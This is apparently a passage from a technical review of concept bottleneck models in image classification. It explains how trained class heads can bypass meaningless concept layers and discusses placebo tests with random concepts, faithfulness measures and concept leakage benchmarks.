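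A side channel may also compensate for a class head that is too simple, rather than for missing concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear class head cannot compute this from the two concept scores alone, but it can if the side channel supplies the combinations "first without second" and "second without first". On the digit sums, models with such simple class heads were accurate when they depended on the side channel and very inaccurate when they did not, so removing the channel there mostly tests the class head.

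Modules can also depend on each other. On skin lesions, AnyBottle trails its teacher by 2.2 points when it uses both guided selection and the adjusted dictionary. It trails by 11.7 points if selection is random instead, and by 12.4 if the dictionary is unadjusted. Removing either module widens the gap by about ten points, but this doesn't mean each module contributes ten points on its own, since the model still trails by about twelve points with either one alone.

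Developers can argue that a module is part of the method and should be judged with it. For example, choosing concepts is AnyBottle's central idea, so its accuracy with randomly chosen concepts would be a poor measure of the method. This argument is correct for a user choosing between finished systems, provided that the comparison includes the annotation and computation each system requires.

The case for judging a method as a package is much weaker when its modules would fit other methods just as well. Any CBM whose class head trains on labels, including LaBo and DN-CBM, can use CBM-Suite's teacher, and any CBM on frozen features can have a residual predictor. If only the new method has such a module, its lead may disappear once the older methods get it too. Guided selection is harder to transfer because it needs a large pool of candidate concepts and a way to locate them in the image, so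 the case for judging AnyBottle as a package is stronger.

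## Why a trained class head can hide a meaningless concept layer

PCBM-h recovers lost accuracy because its residual predictor contributes to the class scores directly from the backbone's features. A plain CBM can often use the same features through its concept scores, as long as its class head is trained on labels. This follows from matrix arithmetic, regardless of what the concepts mean.

### Two linear maps make one

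In most recent CBMs, both steps after the backbone are linear. Substituting c = A f(x) into y = Wc + b gives

y = (WA) f(x) + b

WA is a single matrix that turns features into class scores, like the weights V of a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and list Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM among the affected models. These methods fit A first and freeze it before fitting W, but the two matrices still multiply into one.

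Suppose a backbone has only two features, f₁ and f₂, and somebody gives the CBM two concepts that have nothing to do with birds:

mortgage = f₁ + 2f₂

Tuesday = f₁ + f₂

A linear probe on the features might compute 3f₁ − f₂ for the cardinal and −f₁ + 2f₂ for the blue jay. A class head can get exactly the same scores from the nonsense concepts:

cardinal = −4 × mortgage + 7 × Tuesday

blue jay = 3 × mortgage − 4 × Tuesday

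| Photograph | f₁ | f₂ | Mortgage | Tuesday | Cardinal score | Blue jay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | −1 |
| Blue jay | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The class head assigns both birds the right class, and the explanation for the first is its high score on the concept "Tuesday". Nobody has to design the head's weights to do this, because training on class labels favours any weights that separate the species.

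This works because the two concept scores together determine both features. If the model had only the Tuesday concept, both photographs would score 4 and no class head could tell them apart. In general, a linear head can reproduce any linear probe if A has as many independent rows as there are features. The head's weights are then W = VA⁺, where A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, undoes the concept layer.

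Tapli and colleagues conclude that a linear CBM behaves the same whatever its concept set, but this holds only if there are enough independent concepts and the head is free to use them all. Many models do have enough concepts. Label-free CBM, for example, uses up to 4,751 on ImageNet, more than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

### With fewer concepts than features

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how much of the probe a class head can recover from k random concepts when the backbone has d features. They drew every entry of A from a standard normal distribution, so the concepts have no meaning at all. For one class, they compared the probe's score, v · f(x) + b, with the best approximation that a linear head can build from the random concept scores. The expected squared error E(k) satisfies

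E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖v‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The proof has three steps.

1. If the head gives the concept scores the weights w, its class score is (Aᵀw) · f(x) plus a constant. The vector Aᵀw can be any combination of the k concept directions, so the task is to get as close to v as possible with such a combination.
2. The k random directions span a random k-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace contains a share k/d of the squared length of v, because a random rotation spreads that length evenly over all d dimensions. The part that the head can't reach has a squared length of (1 − k/d) ‖v‖² on average.
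3. Multiplying by λ turns this missing length into the largest error it can cause in the class score.

If the features varied equally in all directions, the bound would be exact, and 512 random concepts on 1,024 features would capture half the variance in the probe's scores.

On CIFAR-100, using the 1,024 features of CLIP ResNet-50, Post-hoc CBM was roughly eight points more accurate with 527 CLIP concepts than with 170 labelled ones. Some of that advantage may come from giving the class head more directions to use.

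On birds, however, Post-hoc CBM lost only 2.4 points with 112 concepts, although its ResNet-18 has 512 features. The concepts may have helped, since they are real bird attributes. But the features of a network trained on 200 species may also lie mostly in fewer than 512 dimensions. The theorem doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the features vary at least a little in every direction.

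### Recovering the features from random concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from features that fill only part of their space. They make three assumptions:

- The features lie on a flat subspace with m dimensions, so f(x) = Uz, where z contains m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1.
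- The original classifier is linear up to the final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities.
- The concept layer is c = σ(A f(x)). A is a random Gaussian matrix with at least m rows, and σ is an invertible function, such as tanh, that acts on each score separately.

The features can then be computed from the meaningless scores. Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(c) = A f(x) = (AU)z. Because A is random, the m columns of AU are independent with probability 1, so its pseudo-inverse recovers z. Multiplying by U gives back the features:

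f(x) = U (AU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

A class head that reconstructs the original image features from the concept scores and then applies the original classifier makes the same prediction as that classifier for every image. If the 1,024-dimensional features of CLIP ResNet-50 lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts would be enough to reconstruct them.

Real features lie near such a subspace at best, so the recovery is approximate. The formula fails with fewer than m concepts, because different values of z can produce the same scores.

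If the features lie on a curved surface instead, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an existing theorem about random projections, which guarantees that distances between feature vectors change by at most a fraction ε if there are enough random concepts. The required number grows in proportion to m, only logarithmically with d, and with 1/ε², which is 100 for a distortion of 10 per cent. More strongly curved surfaces also need more concepts. The guarantee may therefore require more concepts than there are features, in which case ordinary linear collapse applies. The head also has to be flexible enough to follow the curve, like a small neural network.

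The function σ also matters because the formula puts σ⁻¹ inside the class head, and a linear head can't compute the inverse of tanh. In their experiments with random concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a linear head and no σ, so they tested only the linear case and relied on the proof for the nonlinear one.

#### Concepts that are not random

Choosing concept directions at random is just a convenient way to guarantee that they are independent. A concept layer trained on correct labels can pass on the features in the same way.

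*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that CBM training rewards a score for containing information about its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. A score could encode the whole image and still meet the training objective. For example, the crest score might be about 0.9 for cardinals and 0.8 for waxwings. Both values correctly indicate a crest, but a trained class head can use the difference to tell the species apart.

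The proposed remedy is an extra training term that pulls each score towards a value set only by its concept label, such as +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". This penalises any other information in the score. But the term cannot be used for models that have no concept labels, and if the labels came from CLIP, it would reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

### Limiting the concepts for each class

Limiting how many concepts the head can use is one way to make accuracy depend on them again. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in W. They recommend comparing CBMs at the same NEC, for example five.

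Limiting the head to five concepts helps expose a meaningless concept layer because the head then has to build each class's direction v from only five rows of A. If the features varied equally in all directions, five random rows would capture only 0.5 per cent of the variance in a probe's class score on 1,024 features. Even a head that picks the best five from 1,024 random rows captures only around 5 per cent. A single row for a concept that separates the classes, such as "red body", can capture far more.

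A model can reach a low NEC either with a short concept list and a head that uses every concept for every class, or with a long list and a sparse head. The long list with a sparse head is usually better for tasks with many classes, because classes such as the cardinal and the blue jay can then use different concepts. Five concepts would leave out most of what distinguishes 200 species.

Showing users only the five most important concepts does not stop the head from using the rest. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on bird classification by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49 per cent of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81 per cent of LaBo's, so those predictions had depended on concepts outside the top five. It changed only 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's predictions, but that model had about five weights per class to begin with.

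But a low NEC does not always expose a meaningless concept layer. With five concepts per class, a random layer reaches only 18 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP ResNet-50, but 69 per cent on birds with a ResNet-18 trained on bird species. That training has presumably separated the species so widely that they differ along almost any direction. The equal-variance calculation above is much too pessimistic for features like these.

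The limit also can't help if class labels shaped the concept layer, as they did in VLG-CBM with class-specific prompts.

### Does a ReLU prevent the bypass?

Tapli and colleagues propose a different solution. The nonlinear step in CBM-Suite's concept layer is a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It sits between two linear maps:

c = A₂ ReLU(A₁ f(x))

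Because of the ReLU, the concept layer and the linear class head can't be combined into one matrix. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the model can't bypass its concepts and that its accuracy faithfully reflects how relevant those concepts are. But Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a nonlinear function alone does not stop a class head from recovering the features.

Their formula doesn't cover the ReLU, because it isn't invertible. A single ReLU loses information by turning all negative inputs into zero, but a whole layer of them may not. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that large random Gaussian layers with fewer than about 3.4 outputs per input dimension almost always map some different inputs to the same output. In *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, Xie (2026) found the exact condition for a large random layer to keep all inputs distinct, which it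 almost certainly does above a sharp threshold. Xie proved that this threshold is below seven outputs per input dimension, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698.

For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, distinguishing every possible pair of inputs takes about 13,700 ReLU outputs. But slightly more than two outputs per feature are enough to determine a typical input, because it activates about half of the outputs.

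Trained weights can do even better than random ones. For any number a,

ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a

A layer with two ReLU outputs per feature, one for fᵢ and one for −fᵢ, keeps all the information in the features, and A₂ can combine the pairs into any linear concept layer. The ordinary linear CBM is thus a special case of this architecture, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. The ReLU also allows nonlinear concept layers.

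The results rest on different assumptions about the concept layer and the head.

| Argument | Concept layer | Class head | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear collapse | Linear, with as many independent concepts as features | Linear, free to use every concept | The head can match any linear probe |
| Recovery from a subspace | Random linear map, then an invertible function; at least m concepts | Able to undo that function | The head can match the original classifier |
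| Wide ReLU layer | Random Gaussian weights, no bias, more than about 6.7 outputs per input | None specified | The outputs determine the inputs |
| CBM-Suite | Two linear maps with a ReLU between them, fitted to a vision-language model's scores | Linear, with a sparsity penalty | No fixed matrix product replaces both steps in general |

The mathematical results don't conflict, because Schmalwasser and colleagues' result requires a head that can undo the nonlinear function, and CBM-Suite's linear head generally can't. The accuracy figures also suggest that CBM-Suite's trained concept layer is not effectively linear. On ImageNet-100, without a teacher, the linear version gets 87.96 per cent and the ReLU version 82.27, so the ReLU makes some class information harder for the head to use.

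The ReLU version is clearly more sensitive to the concept list than the linear one, but its accuracy still doesn't faithfully reflect the concepts. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the relevant concepts with random strings, its accuracy fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60 per cent. Guessing would give 1 per cent, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on meaningful concepts.

A small experiment could show how much information the ReLU removes and how much it keeps in a form a linear head can't use. One could freeze CBM-Suite's concept scores and train a small neural network on them in place of the linear head. If accuracy with random strings rose close to that of the linear probe, the scores would still contain the information from the features.

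### How the concept layer can vanish without training

Training-free class heads have their own version of the problem. In U-F²-CBM, the weight between a class and a concept is the similarity of their text vectors. Let the columns of P be the text vectors of the concepts, the rows of T those of the class names, and g(x) the image's features after the projection into text space. The concept scores are Pᵀg(x) and the class weights are TP, so

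y = (TP)(Pᵀg(x)) = T (PPᵀ) g(x)

The matrix PPᵀ in the middle is the Gram matrix of the concepts and the only place where the concepts affect the class scores. Sammani and colleagues point out that if it equals the identity matrix, the formula becomes y = T g(x), the classifier without concepts. A multiple of the identity gives the same predictions, since it scales all class scores equally.

The concept layer can cancel out even if the concepts are meaningless. In two dimensions, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have the identity as their Gram matrix, and so does any other pair of perpendicular vectors of length 1. U-F²-CBM uses 20,000 words in a space of only 384 dimensions. If their vectors pointed in random directions, the Gram matrix would stretch every direction by a factor within about 30 per cent of the average, so the concept layer would almost cancel out.

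English words are less evenly spread, so their Gram matrix distorts the features. The projected classifier gets 75.8 per cent without the Gram matrix and 73.9 with it on ResNet-50, and 80.7 and 79.3 on ViT-B/16. If common words score higher here than a language model's concepts, the reason may be that their vectors cover the space more evenly, not that the words describe the images better.

Sammani and colleagues remove class names, their synonyms and their parent categories from the concept list. This makes the explanations more informative, but leaving out a few of the 20,000 vectors in the sum has little effect on the Gram matrix. Class information can still pass through the remaining words.

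Some wrong explanations likewise have almost no effect on accuracy. The text encoder associates "drake", a male duck, with the musician Drake, so U-F²-CBM lists "Rihanna" and "lyric" among the concepts for the bird. Sammani and colleagues reply that such mistakes make up only about 0.01 per cent of the class score. But if all 20,000 concepts contributed equally, each would make up 0.005 per cent, so even a correct concept normally contributes very little.

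The formula is presented as an advantage because it keeps the original classifier's reasoning largely intact, and the words' contributions do add up to the class score. But because the original reasoning is largely intact, high accuracy is weak evidence that the words are right.

The same caution applies to Z-CBM and SpLiCE when they rebuild the image vector closely.

### What a fixed head can't repair

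In the bird example, suppose somebody renames "mortgage" to "red" and "Tuesday" to "blue" without changing how the model computes their scores. The trained head still classifies both photographs correctly because it never used the names. A head with fixed weights from a field guide might use the red score for the cardinal and the blue score for the blue jay. It would classify the first photograph correctly, where red scores 5 and blue scores 4, but it would call the blue jay a cardinal, because red scores 7 and blue scores 4 in that photograph.

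Schmalwasser and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes in 36 classes. When they trained the concept layer on pictures that looked very different from the test images, a trained class head still reached 100 per cent accuracy. A fixed head that used the correct rule for turning concepts into classes reached 21 per cent. For VLG-CBM, the figures were 100 and 4 per cent, where guessing would give about 3. (Its annotator, Grounding DINO, was built for natural photographs and struggled with the shapes, so VLG-CBM's concepts may be much better on birds.)

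Low accuracy with a fixed head doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningless. If every red score came out at half its proper size, the scores would still rank the photographs correctly by redness, but a fixed head might choose the wrong class. A trained head would compensate by doubling the weight on red.

High accuracy is stronger evidence that concept scores match their names when the head is fixed. If a CBM with a trained head identifies 80 per cent of birds, its concept scores contain enough information to recognise the species, whatever the concepts are called. To reach the same accuracy with weights from a field guide, the scores must also follow the named attributes closely enough for the guide's rules to work. Text-similarity heads with thousands of concepts are closer to trained heads, even though they use no class labels, because their weights come from the same vectors as the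 concept scores, so the two change together.

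## Placebo tests with random and irrelevant concepts

A placebo test can show whether a trained class head is able to recognise birds from scores for irrelevant concepts such as "mortgage" and "Tuesday". The experimenter replaces the original concepts with random or irrelevant ones, rebuilds the model and measures accuracy again. Any accuracy that remains can't depend on the meaning of the original concepts. In 2023, Yan, Wang and colleagues found that randomly chosen concepts came close to carefully chosen ones in accuracy once the list was long enough, according to Srivastava and colleagues.

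Some placebo tests replace the concept words with random or irrelevant ones and rerun every step that uses them, while others skip the words and fill the concept layer's matrix A with random numbers. The two kinds of test can produce different results for the same model.

### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept words with either 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "mdacdbud", or terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The comparison below uses ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 backbone and concept scores from SAIL.

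| Concept layer | GPT-3 concepts (%) | Roman-law terms (%) | Random strings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 without a teacher, 90.4 with one | over 85 | over 85 |
| With a ReLU | 82.3 without a teacher, 85.5 with one | – | about 60, with a teacher |

The linear model loses little accuracy even when its explanations consist of meaningless strings like "yeoxs". This is expected, because there are more concepts (2,500) than ResNet-50 features (2,048).

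The ReLU model is much less accurate with random strings, and its results vary more between training runs. The same is true on Places365. But two other differences between the random strings and GPT-3's list could lower accuracy even if meaning played no part. GPT-3's list has 4,751 entries, nearly twice as many as the list of random strings, and a text encoder may place strings of random letters close together, so that their scores largely repeat one another.

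Real words from an unrelated subject would make a better placebo, but Tapli and colleagues ran the ReLU comparison only with random strings. (The Roman-law list isn't entirely irrelevant to photographs either. It includes "record" and "handle".)

### Random directions

Schmalwasser and colleagues drew each row of A at random, without using words, and scaled it to length 1. They then froze the matrix and trained a linear class head with a sparsity penalty. They repeated this with more and more rows on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with CLIP ResNet-50, CUB with a ResNet-18, and Elements (the artificial images of coloured shapes) with a small convolutional network.

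On all four, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts towards that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, trained on real concepts from several sources, did only slightly better than a bottleneck with the same number of random concepts. This is a fairer placebo than the random strings because the number of concepts is matched. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's features from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added concepts, which supports the explanation that the class head gets its information from the features.

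Elements also shows that a failed placebo test does not prove the real concepts are wrong. A Post-hoc CBM whose concept layer was trained on images from the task itself detected the concepts with 100 per cent accuracy, yet random concepts could still support nearly the same class accuracy as the unrestricted classifier. The failure means only that class accuracy is not evidence of whether the concepts are right.

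Passing the placebo test doesn't prove that a model detects its concepts correctly. Suppose an annotating model marks "crest" whenever a bird has a long bill. Bill length helps to separate species, so the CBM would comfortably beat one built on random strings, but its explanations would cite a crest when the model had detected a long bill. The gap between real and random concepts measures how much the result depends on the concept set, not whether each score reflects the concept it is named after.

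#### What an earlier replication found

Schmalwasser and colleagues based their set-up on *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), which had already found that Post-hoc CBMs can reach high accuracy with random concepts. Midavaine and colleagues mainly set out to check three claims by Yuksekgonul and colleagues: that Post-hoc CBMs preserve the original model's performance, that they need no labelled concept dataset, and that users can correct them by editing concept weights. The study confirmed the first two claims but not the third.

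This pattern fits the random-concept result. A model can preserve accuracy without labelled concepts even if its concepts mean nothing, but setting the weight of "dog" for tables to zero helps only if the table score responds to tables. The failed replication is weak evidence that the concepts were wrong, because it may have other causes. Still, editing is a more demanding test of the concepts than accuracy is.

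### Real and random concepts under a cap

Schmalwasser and colleagues let the class head use many concepts at once. Srivastava and colleagues asked what happens when it can use only a few. They capped the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. In the first section's table, the cardinal, tanager and blue jay have eight non-zero weights in total, so that class head has an NEC of 8/3, or about 2.7.

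To reach a chosen NEC, they start with a sparsity penalty strong enough to remove nearly all weights and relax it step by step. When the NEC is close to the target, they delete the smallest remaining weights until it matches exactly. The table compares random concept layers with two real CBMs, both at an NEC of 5 and averaged over NEC caps of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

| Dataset and backbone | Random, NEC 5 (%) | Label-free CBM, NEC 5 (%) | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 (%) | Random, average (%) | Label-free CBM, average (%) | VLG-CBM, average (%) |
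|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 62.2 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 67.9 | 74.0 |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 40.1 | 52.7 | 66.0 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 75.8 |

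In the first four rows, the tight cap separates real from random concepts. With the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Label-free CBM leads the random layer by 6 points on average and by 19 at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM's lead grows from 12 points on average to 32 at an NEC of 5, because its accuracy hardly falls. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the random layer came close to the best possible accuracy once the cap was loose enough.

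The bird results don't follow this pattern. With the ResNet-18, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points at an NEC of 5 and by 4 on average. With CLIP features, Label-free CBM beats random concepts by 13 points on average, but by only 6 at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues describe accuracy at an NEC of 5 as a good measure of the semantic information in the concept layer. That can't be true for the ResNet-18, because random concepts score higher than Label-free CBM despite carrying no semantic information.

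On birds, VLG-CBM leads the other real model by 22 points. Random concepts account for 15 of those points, so at most 7 can be attributed to using real concepts instead of random ones.

The length of the concept list is another confound. Srivastava and colleagues gave the random layer 512 concepts for birds, 1,024 for the CIFAR datasets and 4,096 for ImageNet with CLIP, without matching the length of each real list. A sparse head can pick the five most useful concepts from any list, so a longer list helps even if every concept is random.

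This partly explains the low accuracy of LM4CV, which Yan and colleagues developed after their finding about random concepts. LM4CV learns a short concept list and lets every class use all of it. At an NEC of 5, it therefore has only five concepts for all 200 bird species, and its accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50 is 3.6 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent for random concepts. The random layer does better because each species can use its own five concepts from a list of 512, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether LM4CV's concepts are meaningful.

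#### A placebo that goes through the whole pipeline

VLG-CBM beats a random matrix on every row of the table, but when De Santis and colleagues gave it random words as concepts, it stayed nearly as accurate as its backbone. Both results can hold because the detector's class-specific prompts passed class labels to the random words but not to the random matrix. A placebo can reveal this route only if the placebo goes through every step that the real concepts do, including annotation.

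De Santis and colleagues also replaced NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is measured on individual predictions. NEC counts a weight even if the concept's score is close to zero for the photograph, and because it is an average over classes, it can hide a class that uses far more concepts than the others. NCC is closer to the number of concepts a user would have to read, but it would not have revealed the leak in VLG-CBM, which needed only one or two random words per prediction.

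#### Splitting the decision into steps

Another way to limit the concepts is to split classification into smaller decisions. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, arrange the classes in a tree, built by clustering the average CLIP vector of each class. Every branching point has its own short list of concepts and its own trained weights:

probability of a class = product of the branch probabilities on its path × a learned correction for the class

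In an ordinary CBM, a score for "doors" can contribute to the prediction "cat", but in the tree, "doors" might be available only where the model separates kinds of vehicle. It would then have little influence on how the model distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Wang and Paschke used words from a general English dictionary as their placebo. They report that the tree gains less accuracy from these words than a flat CBM does, while matching the flat model's accuracy with real concepts. The smaller gain is desirable in a bottleneck, but it probably doesn't hold equally at every branching point. Animals and vehicles are so far apart in CLIP's space that a few random concepts may separate them, whereas two breeds of cat are harder to separate. Testing random words at one branching point at a time would show where the concepts matter.

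### Random descriptions in zero-shot classification

The tests so far involve a trained class head. Roth, Kim and colleagues ran an early placebo test without one in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023). DCLIP adds descriptions from a language model to CLIP's class names, such as "strong winds" and "heavy precipitation" for "tornado". To test whether the content of these descriptions matters, they built WaffleCLIP, which adds random words and strings of characters instead.

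WaffleCLIP matched DCLIP's accuracy, and its random descriptions worked slightly better than no descriptions. With CLIP ViT-L/14 and prompts that also named a broad category for the classes, average accuracy over eight datasets was 68.3 per cent without descriptions and 69.1 per cent with random ones.

The explanation for DCLIP differs from the one for trained CBMs. Every DCLIP prompt still contains the class name, so a photograph of a tornado can match "tornado" whatever text follows it. Random additions change each prompt's vector slightly, and averaging several prompts may give a steadier class vector than a single prompt. DCLIP's small gains over plain CLIP are therefore not evidence that the classifier uses strong winds to recognize a tornado.

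This result does not carry over directly to SpLiCE or Z-CBM, which compute class scores from a combination of concept vectors. A comparable placebo would replace their vocabularies with the same number of random vectors, each of the same length as the originals. For Z-CBM, the outcome would probably depend on the lasso penalty, since a weak penalty lets almost any large set of vectors rebuild the image.

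Random vectors might do better than English words in U-F²-CBM, because they would be spread more evenly. The accuracy gap would then measure the spread of the vectors rather than their meaning, so the usual interpretation of a placebo test would be wrong.

### Placebo tests for the measures themselves

Researchers who distrust accuracy often turn to measures of faithfulness, which assess whether an explanation reflects the computation inside a model. Meaningless explanations can also score well on these measures. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) checked several measures used on explanations of ordinary, already trained classifiers. Such an explanation consists of concept directions found in the network and the importance of each concept for each class. The measures compute class outputs from the explanation and compare them with the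 network's real outputs.

Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations of a ResNet-50 that classifies the everyday objects in Caltech-101. The first copies the directions and importances from the network's final layer, so it is perfect. The second keeps the directions but randomizes the importances, and the third randomizes both. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the other two worse scores.

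They compared two existing measures with their own, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). The measure from a method called ICE rebuilds the network's features from the concept scores and runs the original final layer on them. The measure from ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding. SURF has no trained parts and computes each class score directly:

class score = sum over concepts of (importance × concept score)

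The table shows how often each measure's reconstructed output gave the same class as the network. The last column gives SURF's error in the class probabilities, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

| Explanation | ICE measure (%) | ConceptSHAP measure (%) | SURF (%) | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 9.0 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100 | 9.0 | 97.5 | 0.862 |
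| Random importances and directions | 3.3 | 97.6 | 1.3 | 0.883 |

The ICE measure gives the second explanation a perfect score because it ignores importances. ConceptSHAP's measure rates the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. Its trained network has about a million parameters, and like a trained class head, it can make up for what the explanation lacks. (With a different training objective, it scored about 6 per cent on all three explanations, which is no better.)

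The SURF columns also show why agreement on the top class is a poor measure by itself. Random importances barely change this agreement, although they badly distort the rest of the probabilities.

SURF passes the check, but its perfect score on the first explanation is guaranteed because its formula has the same form as the network's final layer. The random explanation is more informative, as a baseline for real methods. When Kumar and Ahuja tested seven such methods on the same network, the best, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. Three others had errors of 0.878, 0.882 and 0.932, about the same as or worse than random directions.

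One of those three, CRAFT, still matched the network's predicted class for 90.6 per cent of images. Its concepts evidently contain something useful, and its high error may come from importances on the wrong scale, which SURF penalises heavily. A score near the placebo's means that the explanation as given doesn't reproduce the network's outputs, but the importances may be the only part that is wrong.

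#### An entropy score that sometimes prefers Roman law

Tapli and colleagues propose a measure for choosing a concept list before training a CBM. A vision-language model scores each image on every concept, and the measure takes the 100 highest scores, turns them into probabilities p and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, which they take as a sign of a suitable list. If all 100 scores were equal, H would be about 4.61.

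With SAIL, the measure works as intended. On ImageNet-100, the average entropy is 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman-law terms and 4.57 for random strings. But Tapli and colleagues' results for other vision-language models contradict their claim that the separation is clear across all datasets and models. With CLIP on ImageNet-100, the GPT-3 concepts and the Roman-law terms are practically tied, at 4.479 and 4.480.

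The Roman-law terms score better in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and vision-language model. One of these is CLIP on CUB, where they score 4.422 and the human-annotated bird attributes score 4.456 (lower is better), so anyone using this measure to choose between the two lists for a CLIP-based bird classifier would choose the Roman-law terms.

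## Tests that score the concepts themselves

A tester can compare the concept scores with the picture instead of judging the concepts by class accuracy. For example, the crest score should be high when a bird has a crest and low when it has none, and it should carry no other information. A trained class head can't distort this test. But someone has to supply the correct answers, or a substitute for them, and that choice can favour one method over another.

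### Correct concepts that carry too much

Leakage is class information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts mean. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a collection of tests for CBMs, measure it for each concept i and average the results:

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(c_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i*, y)/H(y))

Here c_i is the model's score, c_i* is the true value (present or absent) and y is the class. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before the concept is known. The mutual information I is how much of that uncertainty the score or the true value removes.

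With 158 equally common classes, for example, H(y) is about 7.3 bits. If half of the classes have tails, knowing whether there is a tail removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. Suppose the model's tail score falls into four ranges, each typical of a quarter of the classes. The score then removes 2 bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/7.3, or about 0.14.

The clearest case comes from PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes and only 40 concepts, all parts such as "quadruped head" or "boat sail". Alshami and colleagues trained six CBMs with a ResNet-50 backbone on the human part annotations. Three use "hard" concepts, which the class head receives only as zeros and ones, and the other three use "soft" concepts, which it receives as continuous values.

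| Model on PartImageNet | Concepts | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | Hard | – | about 12 |
| AR-CBM | Hard | 98 | 9 |
| SCBM, two versions | Hard | 98 | 10 |
| Original CBM | Soft | 99 | 71 |
| MCBM | Soft | 98 | 72 |
| CEM | Soft, 16 numbers per concept | 98 | 75 |
| ResNet-50 without concepts | – | – | 77 |

The part names cover 11 kinds of things, such as quadrupeds, snakes and cars. The true concepts therefore identify the kind of thing and its visible parts, but they can't distinguish two quadrupeds that show the same parts. A classifier given only the kind, and always predicting the same class for each kind, would get 11 of the 158 classes right, an accuracy of 7 per cent if all classes were equally common. Adding the visible parts evidently raises this to about 12 per cent.

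The original CBM reaches 71 per cent class accuracy. Its concept scores are almost always correct when rounded to yes or no, but correct yes-or-no answers alone give only about 12 per cent. The other 59 points must come from the exact values, such as the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 for "quadruped head". The hard models have the same backbone and nearly the same concept accuracy, but their class heads don't receive the exact values, and these models reach only 9 to 10 per cent.

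Some of the extra detail could be legitimate. A head that fills the picture may score higher than a distant one, and the annotations don't record size. But a head's size in the picture would hardly identify one class among dozens of animals.

MCBM's result is surprising because Almudévar and colleagues designed it to keep extra information out of the scores. Its penalty was evidently too weak at the settings used here.

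The leakage formula may also understate the problem because it examines one concept at a time. Forty scores that each carry a little extra information can together identify a class. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the soft models' near-perfect concept accuracy limits their leakage, but on PartImageNet leakage could still account for about 60 points of class accuracy.

The same six models show little sign of leakage on CUB, the bird dataset. The hard ones reach 72 to 73 per cent accuracy, the soft ones 70 to 74, and the ResNet-50 without concepts 73. CUB's species-level concept labels already determine the class, so information leaked through soft concepts can add little accuracy. Comparing hard and soft accuracy therefore reveals leakage only when the concept list is too limited for the task.

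#### Birds with one attribute replaced

Five of the six models also have a concept accuracy of 95 or 96 per cent on CUB, while MCBM has 72 per cent. Alshami and colleagues tested them on SUB, a set of synthetic bird images with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of images, which is worse than guessing, and correctly classified the old one as absent in 50 to 61 per cent.

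This is probably because the models recognise the species and recall its list of attributes. If a cardinal had blue wings, such a model would still predict red ones. Species-level labels reward this behaviour, and ordinary test photographs can't reveal it because their labels follow the same lists.

### Concepts learned from the wrong pictures

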